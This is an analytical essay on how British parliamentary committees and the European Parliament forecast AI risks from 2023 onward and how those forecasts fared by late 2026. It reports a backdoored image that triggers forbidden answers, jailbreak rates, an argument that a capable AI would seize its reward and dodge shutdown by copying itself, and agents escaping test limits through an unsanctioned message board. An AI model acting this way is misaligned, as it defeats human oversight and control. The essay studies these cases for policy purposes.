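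The main witness on cybercrime was Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group. In the September session of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he said that his firm saw "little to no direct evidence" of AI in the incidents it dealt with, and some anecdotal evidence of fake emails, fake websites and cloned voices elsewhere. He judged the increase in risk "small to moderate". This is good evidence about September 2023 because Anley sees real attacks, but he was describing how much AI had added to the risk so far, while the committee was forecasting how much damage attacks would do by 2027. A small gain for attackers can still contribute to a very large loss if the target is rich or badly defended, as the committee noted when it cited the WannaCry attack of 2017. WannaCry cost the National Health Service £92 million, which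 is only "limited" on the scale.

Lyric Jain, who runs Logically, a company that tracks disinformation, told the inquiry that Russia's Internet Research Agency had spent $10–20 million on its campaign around the 2016 US election, and that experts believed someone could now replicate it for about $1,000. His company had also found that 85% of a sample of disinformation requests got past the models' safeguards. Baroness Harding called his answer "dangerously clear" and moved on to the next witness. Nobody asked which experts he meant, or whether cheap material would persuade anyone. The $1,000 figure is a claim about capability, and it does not support the much harder claim that such propaganda would affect an election.

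The scale also cannot express some of these harms well, such as the damage done by abuse images or by lost public trust in an election result, because it counts deaths, casualties and money. It works better for terrorism. The report notes that terrorists killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021. On this scale, those eighteen years of attacks together count as one "moderate" event.

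### Catastrophe: "not likely" within three years

The committee described three ways AI might cause a catastrophe. A model could help someone release a biological or chemical agent. AI agents could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks with little human help, improving themselves as they went. Or a model built into the power grid, water supply or a military system could suddenly fail, and engineers might struggle to fix it because they did not understand how it worked.

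The peers concluded that such events were "not likely" within three years but that nobody could rule them out. They attributed this view to "the majority of our evidence", citing in a footnote written submissions from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the government's technology department, along with one exchange from the September session. Three of the five submissions came from companies that build the models. These companies know more than most about what is coming, but the committee acknowledged elsewhere that some organizations have reasons to exaggerate or downplay risks.

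The exchange does little to support the conclusion. Stowell had asked Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, and Stuart Russell, who had testified to the US senators in July, whether LLMs posed a "limited" or an "existential" risk. Blunsom defined a limited risk as anything short of human extinction and said LLMs posed that kind. Under his definition, an attack that killed 50,000 people would also count as limited, so his answer is not evidence about whether an event with a thousand deaths was likely by 2027.

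The evidence about each route is more useful. On biology, the committee cited a 2023 paper by Kevin Esvelt and colleagues as evidence that models could already identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explain how to engineer them and suggest suppliers unlikely to raise the alarm. It also noted that an attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably sophisticated facilities. The senators did not ask about these obstacles after Amodei's testimony, but the peers at least set out both sides. On cyberattacks, the peers cited research suggesting that agents could not yet carry them out, and a government assessment that AI was unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025. They also cited a forum post about a rumoured breakthrough at OpenAI, which is weak evidence.

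All this makes "not likely" a reasonable judgement for early 2024, but the phrase is vague. One reader could take it to mean a 5% chance and another a 40% chance, and a government would prepare very differently for each.

Two other witnesses supported the remedy more than the forecast. John McDermid, a professor at the University of York who studies safety-critical systems, said that the aviation industry designs software so that engineers can find faults quickly, but that nobody could yet do this kind of analysis for LLMs. Russell said that a nuclear operator must show a regulator how rarely its design will fail, whereas an AI developer probably couldn't even guarantee that its system would not copy itself. He also described a picture of the Eiffel Tower that his group had invisibly altered so that a model shown it would answer forbidden questions. The committee later recommended that developers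 build systems that are safe by design rather than add safeguards afterwards. Both witnesses' evidence supports that aim, although neither could say how to achieve it.

### The missing warning indicators

On November 28, 2023, Baroness Fraser asked Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, whether Britain had credible warning indicators for the full range of AI risks. Fraser said other fields have them and gave pandemics as an example. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), McLean answered that there could not yet be indicators for catastrophic risks, because nobody had "an engineer's description" of the path from the present to a catastrophe. For a pandemic, she said, she could set out in detail what would have to happen after a single case of swine flu. She also said that this branch of science had no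 tradition of checking whether others could reproduce a result.

Baroness Healy had asked Jain a similar question in September, and he had talked about elections. McLean, who was well placed to know, gave a clear answer, and the committee acted on it. It called the gap an "intelligence blind spot". As an immediate priority, it wanted the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, to publish an account of the "engineering pathways" that could lead to catastrophe, with warning indicators for them. The wording closely follows McLean's answer.

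The finding is in tension with the forecast in the paragraph before it. If nobody can describe how a catastrophe would come about or recognize progress toward one, it is hard to be confident that it is more than three years away. The committee could have argued from what models were then unable to do, but it did not explain how fast it expected those limits to disappear.

The government never answered the request directly. In April 2024, the technology secretary, Donelan (2024), gave a single reply to all 14 of the committee's findings and recommendations on risk. She described a new AI risk register covering both catastrophic and immediate risks, the AISI's tests for misuse and loss of control, and the forthcoming International AI Safety Report. She did not mention pathways or warning indicators, which the committee had called an immediate priority in February. Stowell (2024) wrote back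 on May 2 to press the government on copyright, competition and university funding, but did not raise the omission. Donelan (2024) did not address it in her reply two weeks later.

When the Lords debated the report in November 2024, Stowell said that Britain still needed better early warning indicators, especially as AI systems became able to act on their own, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Lord Vallance, the science minister in the new Labour government, told peers that the AISI had just published a detailed report on its tests of an Anthropic model before release. Such tests measure what one model can do, but they don't identify a pathway to disaster, meaning which abilities would lead to it, who would use them and with what access.

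The AISI came closer in December 2025 with its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which charted changes in models' abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and self-replication. These trends could serve as warning indicators, but only if someone decides in advance what level should trigger a response. The closest thing to a pathway is the International AI Safety Report's set of three conditions for loss of control, but the UN's scientific panel recognized them in the Hugging Face breach only after it had happened.

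### Existential risk and the probability yardstick

The committee was most precise about existential risk, which it described as a global threat to human life. It found it "almost certain" that no such risk would materialize within three years and "highly likely" that none would within ten. It also saw a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of existential risks materializing, but gave no date.

British intelligence analysts use these phrases as defined by the government's probability yardstick, which assigns each one a range and leaves gaps between the ranges so that analysts do not argue over a percentage point. When the committee discusses these risks, it uses the phrases without citing the yardstick or saying whether its definitions apply.

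| Yardstick term | Probability | What the committee applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | An existential catastrophe, no date given |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | No existential catastrophe within ten years |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | No existential catastrophe within three years |

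Read this way, the statements contradict each other. If it is 80–90% likely that no existential catastrophe will happen within ten years, the chance of one in that time is 10–20%. A remote chance is at most 5%, and the chance of a catastrophe ever happening can't be lower than the chance of it happening in the next decade. The committee probably used "highly likely" in its everyday sense, to mean a little less sure than "almost certain". But a minister used to reading intelligence reports could fairly have taken the sentence as a warning of at least a one-in-ten chance of global disaster by 2034. The committee also described catastrophes as "not likely", a term that isn't on the yardstick. The closest term is "unlikely", which would put the chance at 25–35%.

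The evidence supports the three-year judgement well. Russell told the peers that LLMs were "a piece of the puzzle" but could not make and carry out long-term plans, which an AI system would need in order to overcome human resistance. He said that a Go-playing program can look 60 or 70 moves ahead, but a robot that sends its motors a command every millisecond would use up 70 steps in less than a tenth of a second. People manage by planning at a high level, such as deciding to attend a meeting, and filling in the details later. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute told the committee that current capabilities were "meaningfully different" from those that an existential threat would require. No witness quoted in the report expected anyone to build a system with the required capabilities and lose control of it by 2027.

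The ten-year judgement has weaker support. Blunsom did not see "a strong existential risk from large language models", but his remark covered only LLMs, and other kinds of AI may arrive within ten years. Russell would not say with any certainty that researchers needed more than 20 years to overcome the systems' shortcomings. Just before that, he had said that some distinguished colleagues thought there might be as little as five years left to work out what to do. The report quotes his remark about 20 years but omits the one about five. Russell called himself more conservative than those colleagues, so the committee did not misstate his own view, but it left out the session's only evidence for a date well within its ten-year window.

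The best numerical support for the forecast comes from surveys the committee cited, which estimated a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. If an existential catastrophe requires AI at least that capable, its chance over roughly the same period can't be higher than 10%, and "highly likely not" follows. The committee took these figures from a government discussion paper but did not make this argument itself. Russell had also described routes to catastrophe that don't require superhuman AI, such as chatbots gradually making countries more hostile to each other until they fight a nuclear war. "It frightened the life out of me," said Lord Griffiths, a Labour peer. Stowell asked Russell what else current systems lacked, but nobody asked either professor for a probability.

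In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. This was a personal estimate, and he judged current models to be low-risk. Taken literally, the committee's "highly likely not" allows a 10–20% chance, so its forecast and Hubinger's overlap, although the committee's decade ends in early 2034 and Hubinger's in 2036. The committee clearly did not mean anything so alarming, since it calls concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" in its executive summary. In the chapter's own conclusion, it does not use that word and says only that it hopes such concerns will decline as understanding grows.

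### The case for opportunity, and Lord Strasburger's objection

The forecasts supported a larger argument about the government's priorities. In spring 2023, ministers set up a taskforce to build up British capability in large general-purpose models and encourage their safe use. By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and emphasised evaluating risk, and in November it became the AISI. Meanwhile, ministers had disbanded the AI Council and another advisory board on the technology's benefits. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told the committee that the government had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks".

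Moez Draief, managing director of the AI company Mozilla.ai, told the committee that people often learn the skills AI safety needs by working on commercial models, so a country that neither builds nor tests models will lack those skills. The committee agreed that lasting leadership in safety required strong companies and universities, and told the government to "rebalance" towards innovation and tackling more immediate harms.

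The report has weaker evidence of a shift in spending than of a shift in attention. It puts the AISI's funding at £100 million over two years, but it also records that the government promised £900 million for computing in March 2023 and another £500 million that November, mostly for researchers and businesses. McLean told the peers that the work was still balanced. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce, defended the order of priorities, saying that the national security problems had to come first.

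The report also claims that worrying about existential risk distracts from other work, citing a lawyer and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The closest it comes to an example is the government's slow progress in setting up teams to help regulators with AI. At the end of November 2023, regulators still did not know how those teams would work. The committee blamed "prioritisation choices", but a delay in one part of a department does not show that its officials were thinking about extinction instead.

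In the November 2024 debate, Griffiths recalled that he had disagreed when Wooldridge urged the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee at the outset to keep its focus on the positive. Wooldridge's advice does not make the committee's conclusions wrong, but the committee described his role as mainly technical, and whether to concentrate on benefits or dangers is not a technical question.

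Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who was not on the committee, made the sharpest criticism. He pointed out that the committee had spent seven of its 259 paragraphs on existential risk and had then relied on hope. He argued that even a very low probability does not justify leaving an existential disaster to luck, because nobody gets a second chance after one. He quoted the astronomer Lord Rees, who had compared paying to prevent such events to buying fire insurance.

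The insurance argument is much stronger than the paragraph count, which proves little because a short treatment can be right. Britain has about 67 million people, so a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all of them represents 67,000 expected deaths, 67 times the committee's threshold for a catastrophe. The committee went from a likelihood to a conclusion about priorities without discussing how much precaution that likelihood would justify. A defender of the report could reply that precautions are worth taking only if they work, and that nobody had shown which policies would reduce the risk or by how much. That is a fair objection to any particular measure, but it doesn't support calling the concern exaggerated.

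Vallance replied that experts disagreed. Yann LeCun of Meta considered the fear "preposterously ridiculous", while Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, thought it was time to confront the danger. Vallance said that a government risk team would monitor risks, including what he called "autonomous harm".

The committee called reliance on companies' voluntary agreements naïve and recommended compulsory tests for the riskiest models, with powers to suspend a release or order a recall. This matches Russell's advice that regulators should set requirements that developers must meet. The recommendation is harder to reconcile with the committee's view that extensive legislation aimed solely at LLMs would be premature, because the government would need a law to obtain those powers. Donelan accepted that some binding rules would eventually be necessary but refused to hurry. Vallance promised legislation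 for the handful of companies with the most advanced models but defended voluntary testing as the correct approach.

### Grading the three-year forecasts

With two months of the window left, most of the committee's forecasts can be graded.

| Forecast to February 2027 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| More capable open models will spread ("highly likely") | Correct |
| AI will make existing crimes easier, rather than create new kinds of risk | Half right |
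| Near-term harms will be minor to moderate | In dispute |
| A catastrophe is "not likely" | Holding |
| An existential catastrophe is "almost certain" not to happen | Holding |

The committee deserves little credit for its last two forecasts. Almost everyone who testified would have agreed that humanity would survive until 2027, including Russell's most worried colleagues. No biological attack, cyberattack or infrastructure failure involving AI is known to have reached the committee's threshold for catastrophe. But if "not likely" meant a 30% chance of catastrophe within three years, a forecast of 3% would have been more accurate.

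The forecast about crime was right that criminals and state-linked groups would take up AI, and they have used it mostly for familiar kinds of attack. It missed how soon AI agents would themselves become a danger. In 2024 the committee listed agents that could carry out sophisticated exploits as a possible route to catastrophe, but said they did not yet exist. No criminal directed the agents behind the Hugging Face breach. This new kind of risk arrived within the three years, though the committee had said it could not rule out sudden leaps in capability and so was not caught entirely by surprise.

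The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, is the hardest case. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported the following month in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...*. The loss is £4.5–5.3 billion at exchange rates between $1.20 and $1.40 to the pound. That makes it "significant" on the committee's scale, the level between "moderate" and "catastrophic".

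AI was involved in the Binance hack, but it is unclear how much it mattered. A Futurism article on Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that Binance's AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps did not require AI. On his account, AI helped the hackers because Binance was using it.

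The committee never said how to count losses in which AI played a part, so it is unclear whether this theft contradicts the forecast. If any such loss counts in full, the forecast failed, because the theft was many times larger than a moderate event. If only the extra damage due to AI counts, someone would have to estimate what the hackers could have stolen without the tool, and nobody has published such an estimate. The National Risk Register also covers harm to the United Kingdom, and Binance's customers live all over the world, so the British share of the loss may well have been moderate or less.

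The second rule is the fairest, since the committee was forecasting what LLMs would add to crime. It leaves the result open until there is better evidence about the tool's role. The committee deserves some credit for anticipating the method of attack, since it warned in its section on cybercrime that attackers might target AI models themselves to extract sensitive information or influence what the models do. But it based its estimate of the damage on how little AI was helping attackers in 2023, and a company that gives an AI tool access to valuable systems can lose a great deal even if the attackers have no AI of their own.

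## The House of Commons science committee, 2022–26

The Lords committee finished its work in seven months. Its Commons counterpart, which scrutinizes the government's science policy, spent nineteen months on a broader inquiry into how to govern AI. The inquiry opened on October 20, 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and closed in May 2024, after MPs had questioned 33 witnesses and collected more than 100 written submissions. Greg Clark, a Conservative, chaired it throughout. The committee returned to the subject in the next parliament under its current chair, Labour's Chi Onwurah.

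### Cohen's argument about reward

The first public session, on January 25, 2023, opened with a panel of two Oxford researchers: Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student in engineering. Tracey Crouch, a Conservative, asked Cohen what risks AI posed to its users. According to the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he replied that superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost any task, carries a different class of risk, that "it could kill everyone". Osborne later endorsed everything Cohen had said.

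Cohen's reasoning began with reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI to pursue long-term goals. The system acts, receives a reward when the result is good, and learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Cohen compared this to training a dog with treats. The dog does as it is told because that is its only way to get a treat, but if it finds the treat cupboard it can help itself. A bear would probably take the whole bag by force. Cohen argued that an AI system able to interfere with its own reward would be in the bear's position, and its algorithm would favour seizing control of the reward. It would then put all the energy it could into keeping that control, leaving none for people.

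An invented example shows why such a system might look obedient for a long time. Suppose it can score up to one point on each of 1,000 tasks, and honest work averages 0.9 points per task, or 900 in total. If it tries to take over the scoring instead, it gets all 1,000 points if it succeeds and none if it fails. The attempt has a higher expected score than honest work only if its chance of success is above 90%. A weak system has almost no chance, so it does the work. A much stronger one trained in the same way may have a chance above 90%, so the weak system's good behaviour is poor evidence of how the stronger one will behave. Cohen told the MPs that running a system through "a bunch of tests" would not help much against a truly catastrophic failure.

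The argument relies on two weak assumptions. The first is that a system trained with rewards pursues the reward itself. It might instead acquire habits that happened to earn rewards during training, as a dog may keep fetching sticks after the treats stop. The second is that AI could outwit people in the real world as it does in games, which Cohen called the only difficult part to get one's head around. Osborne had told the MPs minutes earlier that games suit AI unusually well because the rules are clear and a player can usually see the whole board.

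Cohen limited his claim to agents that plan far ahead using a learned model of the world. He did not expect this outcome from systems that only make predictions or those that imitate people, which he thought could bring enormous economic benefits. He wanted a law aimed at the planning algorithms, which he thought would be easier to define than "AI". The distinction has since become harder to apply. ChatGPT's main skill in 2023 was imitating human text, but developers now use rewards to train similar models to carry out long tasks.

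### What the MPs asked

The MPs challenged Cohen, whereas the US senators did not challenge Amodei when he gave them his forecast about biological weapons. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative who co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI, asked why people couldn't just pull the plug. Cohen said that they could today, but that a much cleverer system would avoid raising alarm while people could still turn it off, and might first copy itself to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic, said he didn't want to go down that rabbit hole, and changed the subject. According to the committee's final report, the AISI said in February 2024 that it would test whether models could replicate themselves and deceive people.

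Aaron Bell, another Conservative, asked better questions, starting with whether the AI risk was like the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN might destroy the universe. He also asked whether the AI risk could realistically happen within 30 years. Cohen said yes. He said academics had looked closely at both fears and dismissed the one about CERN, but the one about AI still seemed concerning. Bell then asked whether the complexity of the natural world might limit AI. Cohen said the only limit was physics, and that people had once denied that heavier-than-air flight was possible while birds flew around them. His reply is a good argument that human-level AI is possible, but it doesn't indicate when to expect it.

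Bell also asked for predictions for five, ten and twenty years ahead. Osborne was confident only about the next five years, when he expected AI to automate routine work and leave leadership and negotiation to people. Cohen saw a small chance of "something like this" within five years (by January 2028) and a chance that it would take another 60, but nobody asked him to quantify the small chance.

The two men's oral evidence consisted of reasoning and analogy. Nobody asked whether any existing system had tampered with its reward, or whether an experiment could show one starting to. Asking either question would have shown how much of the argument rested on observation. Osborne did make one claim that an MP could have checked on a phone. He said ChatGPT couldn't work out how to join two pieces of paper using only scissors and a sticking plaster, which almost any child could do.

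### From twelfth challenge to "here and now"

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, on August 31, 2023. It listed twelve challenges in governing AI, from bias and privacy through copyright and jobs to the "existential challenge". The heading for this last challenge is cautious: some people think AI is a major threat to human life, and if that is possible, governance must protect national security.

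That passage cites both Oxford witnesses on how countries might cooperate against the danger from AI, but it omits Cohen's reasons for thinking there was a danger. The committee quoted his comparison of AI to a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would kill everyone if pressed. He argued that no country would race to the button once all of them understood what it did. The MPs also cited Osborne's hope that controls on nuclear weapons might serve as a template.

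The sceptics quoted there did not address his reasoning either. Joelle Pineau, then vice-president of AI research at Meta, objected that a focus on human-level AI crowds out discussion of any other outcome. Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at MIT Technology Review, suggested that "if something sounds like bad science fiction, maybe it is". The committee took both remarks from the magazine's newsletters, so MPs had not been able to question Pineau or Heaven about them. It also took two of the most alarming statements from newspapers. Ian Hogarth of the AI taskforce warned about "God-like AI", and Matt Clifford, a government adviser, said that within two years models could pose threats that would kill many people. The committee reported these views without choosing between them.

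Elsewhere in the interim report, the committee did take a position. It wrote that AI should not be seen as creating "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions", because humans instruct a tool and use what it produces. Osborne had said that the AI of the day was very far from human-level intelligence, which supports the committee's view as a description of early 2023. But that view does not answer Cohen, who was talking about later systems, and later events have undermined it. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs about several incidents that summer in which agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. Narayan said in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that in each incident, how the agent went about its task "was decided by the agent alone".

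The final report, published on May 28, 2024, kept all twelve challenges and proposed a solution to each. Its section on existential risk mentions neither Cohen nor Osborne, but it does quote an argument very like Cohen's from the interim version of the International AI Safety Report. That version warned that AI agents might accumulate resources, interfere with oversight and avoid being switched off, because doing so would help them reach their goals.

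The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) quotes an international study that found no consensus among experts about how likely the worst outcomes were, including loss of control. The committee then accepted the government's view from March 2023 that existential risks were "high impact but low probability", writing that this "appears to be accurate". If the experts disagreed about the probability, the committee needed some other reason to call it low. It gave none, and the judgement did not come from anything it had learned since January 2023. The committee recommended that regulators concentrate on "here-and-now impacts" and left existential risk mainly to the national security services, with support from the AI Safety Institute. That division of labour is defensible even if the risk is high, because a regulator of banks or broadcasters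 can do little about it.

The committee also softened its position on legislation. In 2023 it wanted a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech, the government's annual list of planned laws. In 2024 it asked only that the next government "stand ready" to legislate. To its credit, it also asked ministers which measures of model performance or computing power would trigger a decision, and wanted quarterly reviews of whether AI had reached them. These measures would have served as the warning indicators that the Lords had found missing.

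### The AISI's access to unreleased models

In their final report, the MPs accepted that the inner workings of some models would remain unexplained and told regulators to concentrate on testing outputs, the approach Cohen had thought weakest against catastrophe. For the most capable models, this testing depended on whether the AISI could get access to them before their public release.

Clifford had told the committee that at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, nine developers agreed to let governments test their models for the most extreme risks before release. Emran Mian, a senior official, said that without such testing companies would be "marking their own homework". In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed this, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not. The committee called this a serious concern if true. It asked the government to list the models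 that the AISI had tested before release, summarize the findings, and say whether developers had made or refused any changes. It also asked ministers to name any company that had denied access and give its reasons.

These were good requests because a minister could not answer them with a statement of confidence. The government took 227 days to reply instead of the promised 60, though a general election and a change of government came in between. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the reply on January 10, 2025, as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. The law firm Burges Salmon counted 62 recommendations and noted that the government had responded to each. According to *Governance of AI*, a summary by another law firm, Wiggin, ministers promised to give the AISI a basis in law and to consult on binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models.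 They also said that work was continuing on securing access agreements, which a summit fourteen months earlier was supposed to have settled.

Access had improved by then, as the AISI's November 2024 report on an Anthropic model showed. By October 2025 the AISI had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after (Narayan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). But the arrangement was still voluntary, and outsiders still could not see its gaps. In a parliamentary question in January 2026, the government was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the AISI their newest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The committee had asked a similar question in 2024. The government replied that it gives no "running commentary" on access, for commercial and security reasons (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

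Those reasons may justify keeping some test results secret, but they are less convincing as grounds for hiding a company's refusal to be tested. In September 2026, one such refusal became public anyway. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the model was Mythos 5.1, and this was the first time Anthropic had left the AISI out of its pre-release tests. Sixteen days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the AISI would not see a second Anthropic model.

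This time there was a cause that the MPs of 2024 had not considered. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British tested them, "because they're American companies". On October 12 Narayan said that the AISI would keep its early access after all, according to Stan (2026) in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. The committee had treated access as a question of whether companies would keep a promise, but a promise made by Anthropic or OpenAI at Bletchley could not bind the US government.

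### American models and the September letter

The committee had already turned to Britain's dependence on American models, publishing a report on it in July 2026 after American restrictions. This change of subject did follow new evidence, since the restrictions had made a hypothetical weakness real. The episode in September then supported the committee's concern, because the body that Britain had set up to check frontier models turned out to depend on Washington too.

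The restrictions showed that Britain could lose access to a model, but they had no bearing on whether people can keep control of one, which was Cohen's subject. The two concerns can lead to opposite policies. A government worried about dependence may want to build powerful models at home as fast as it can, while one worried about control may want everybody to slow down.

Within weeks, another event, the Hugging Face breach, brought the committee back to the subject of control. Onwurah wrote to Narayan about the breach on September 4, 2026. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she noted that the OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. She asked how the government assessed the incident, whether the rules for reporting such incidents were adequate, how confident it was in developers' pre-release tests, and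 whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She requested an answer by September 18.

The breach is the kind of evidence that was missing in January 2023. Agents got around limits people had set for them, as Cohen had said a capable system might. The breach does not show that the agents were trying to seize a reward signal, and they were far from superhuman across all domains. Still, Metcalfe's "rabbit hole" now looks like a question that deserved more than one reply.

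Onwurah's questions were timely but easier to deflect than those of 2024, because a minister could answer them by simply expressing confidence, while the earlier request for a list of tested models required a specific answer. Her letter, sent five days before the news about Mythos 5.1, also did not ask which models the AISI had seen. Half of it concerned Clifford, who had described the developers' promise to the committee in 2023. He had since taken what she called a global lobbying role at Anthropic, one of those developers, while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it involving AI. She said this was a clear conflict of interest.

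Three days after the letter, Narayan made a statement to the whole House about the summer's incidents. He disclosed that the AISI itself had reported one of them. He also said that the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, a rate of more than fivefold a year. He may also have written back to Onwurah, but he set out his position on regulation in a letter on September 23 to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade. Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left open whether voluntary commitments were enough.

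Byrne's committee then did much of what the science committee might have done next. On October 13 it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, with the AISI and government officials on the last panel, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The US senators had never got a company and its former staff into the same hearing. On November 18, the committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's protection against dangerous AI. The second was that the government still had no legal power to demand access to a model.

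## The European Parliament and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Britain has no equivalent power. The EU's rules grew out of amendments that two committees of the European Parliament adopted in May 2023. Unlike the committees in London, these could write their conclusions directly into a law, but they then had to negotiate with national governments. Those negotiations produced the threshold on which the strictest duties now depend. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more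 than 10^25 operations.

### A law about uses

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI. It banned a few, set strict requirements for high-risk ones, and required transparency about some others. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) recounts that the Commission expected high-risk uses to make up 5–15% of AI applications. Suppliers of pre-trained models appeared in recital 60, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the law, alongside sellers of software tools and data. The recital's only demand was that these suppliers "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the companies that built and used the finished systems.

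Kutterer explains that the Commission was thinking mostly of models trained for one task, such as classifying images. The approach suits those models, because a company that builds a tool for screening job applicants knows what the tool is for and can ask its supplier for the information it needs. It suits general-purpose models badly, because their developers cannot foresee every use and their customers cannot see how they were trained.

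National governments, negotiating in the Council, changed this only a little. Their position extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the details for later. A developer could avoid the requirements by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. The governments adopted this position on December 6, 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### What the committees added in May 2023

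The internal market and civil liberties committees handled the Act jointly, with Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, as rapporteurs. The title of Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’* suggests that their first draft, which the committees debated in May 2022, still concentrated on uses of AI. ChatGPT led members to reconsider and postpone a vote planned for April 26, 2023, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*. The committees voted on May 11 instead, with 84 members in favor, 7 against and 12 abstaining, and the full Parliament adopted its position on June 14.

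The new Article 28b covered foundation models, which other companies can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable harm from their models to health, safety, rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. Developers of generative models would have to disclose that AI had produced the output, design the models not to generate illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. But the committees did not classify foundation models as "high-risk" by default, so the Act's heaviest requirements would not apply to them automatically, as Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) points out. The committees set no compute threshold and created no separate category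 for systemic risk.

The evidence that led members to Article 28b is much harder to establish. The clearest prompt was the launch of ChatGPT. In the plenary debate of June 13, Tudorache credited an earlier special committee on AI, which he had chaired, with making members better prepared than ever (European Parliament, 2023). That committee had finished its work before ChatGPT existed, so it could supply general knowledge but not an assessment of the models that had changed members' minds. Several other committees contributed formal opinions, including the industry committee, whose rapporteur was Eva Maydell.

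Outside groups also influenced the text. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), an analysis by a civil-society group, credited the committees with including safeguards that a broad coalition of organizations had campaigned for. Jess Weatherbed reported in The Verge that Commission documents obtained by Time magazine showed OpenAI had lobbied for several amendments, and that some of its suggestions ended up in the legislation. Lawmakers had considered classifying all general-purpose systems as high-risk, but the final text did not.

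This record shows what each participant wanted, but it contains no example of members testing a claim about what the models could do. Article 28b made such tests less necessary because it left developers to find the risks themselves. But it still relied on the claim that developers and outside experts could find those risks before release, which Amodei's testimony to US senators that July gave reason to doubt.

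### From Article 28b to 10^25

Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council of the European Union and the Commission then worked out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. Spain, which chaired the Council, described its compromise to the other governments in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a restricted note dated November 28. Spain said the compromise contained "only very limited obligations" for general-purpose models and relied on codes of practice. The compromise divided the models into two tiers, with extra duties for those that posed systemic risk. Negotiators reached a political agreement on December 8.

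| | Parliament, June 2023 | Council presidency, November 28 | Agreement, December 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess and reduce risks | All foundation-model developers | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| Who must evaluate models | All foundation-model developers | All general-purpose model developers | Developers of models with systemic risk |
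| Compute threshold | None | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 10,000 European business users | Not used | A second threshold | A factor the Commission may consider |
| How the Commission updates the threshold | Not applicable | Implementing act | Delegated act |

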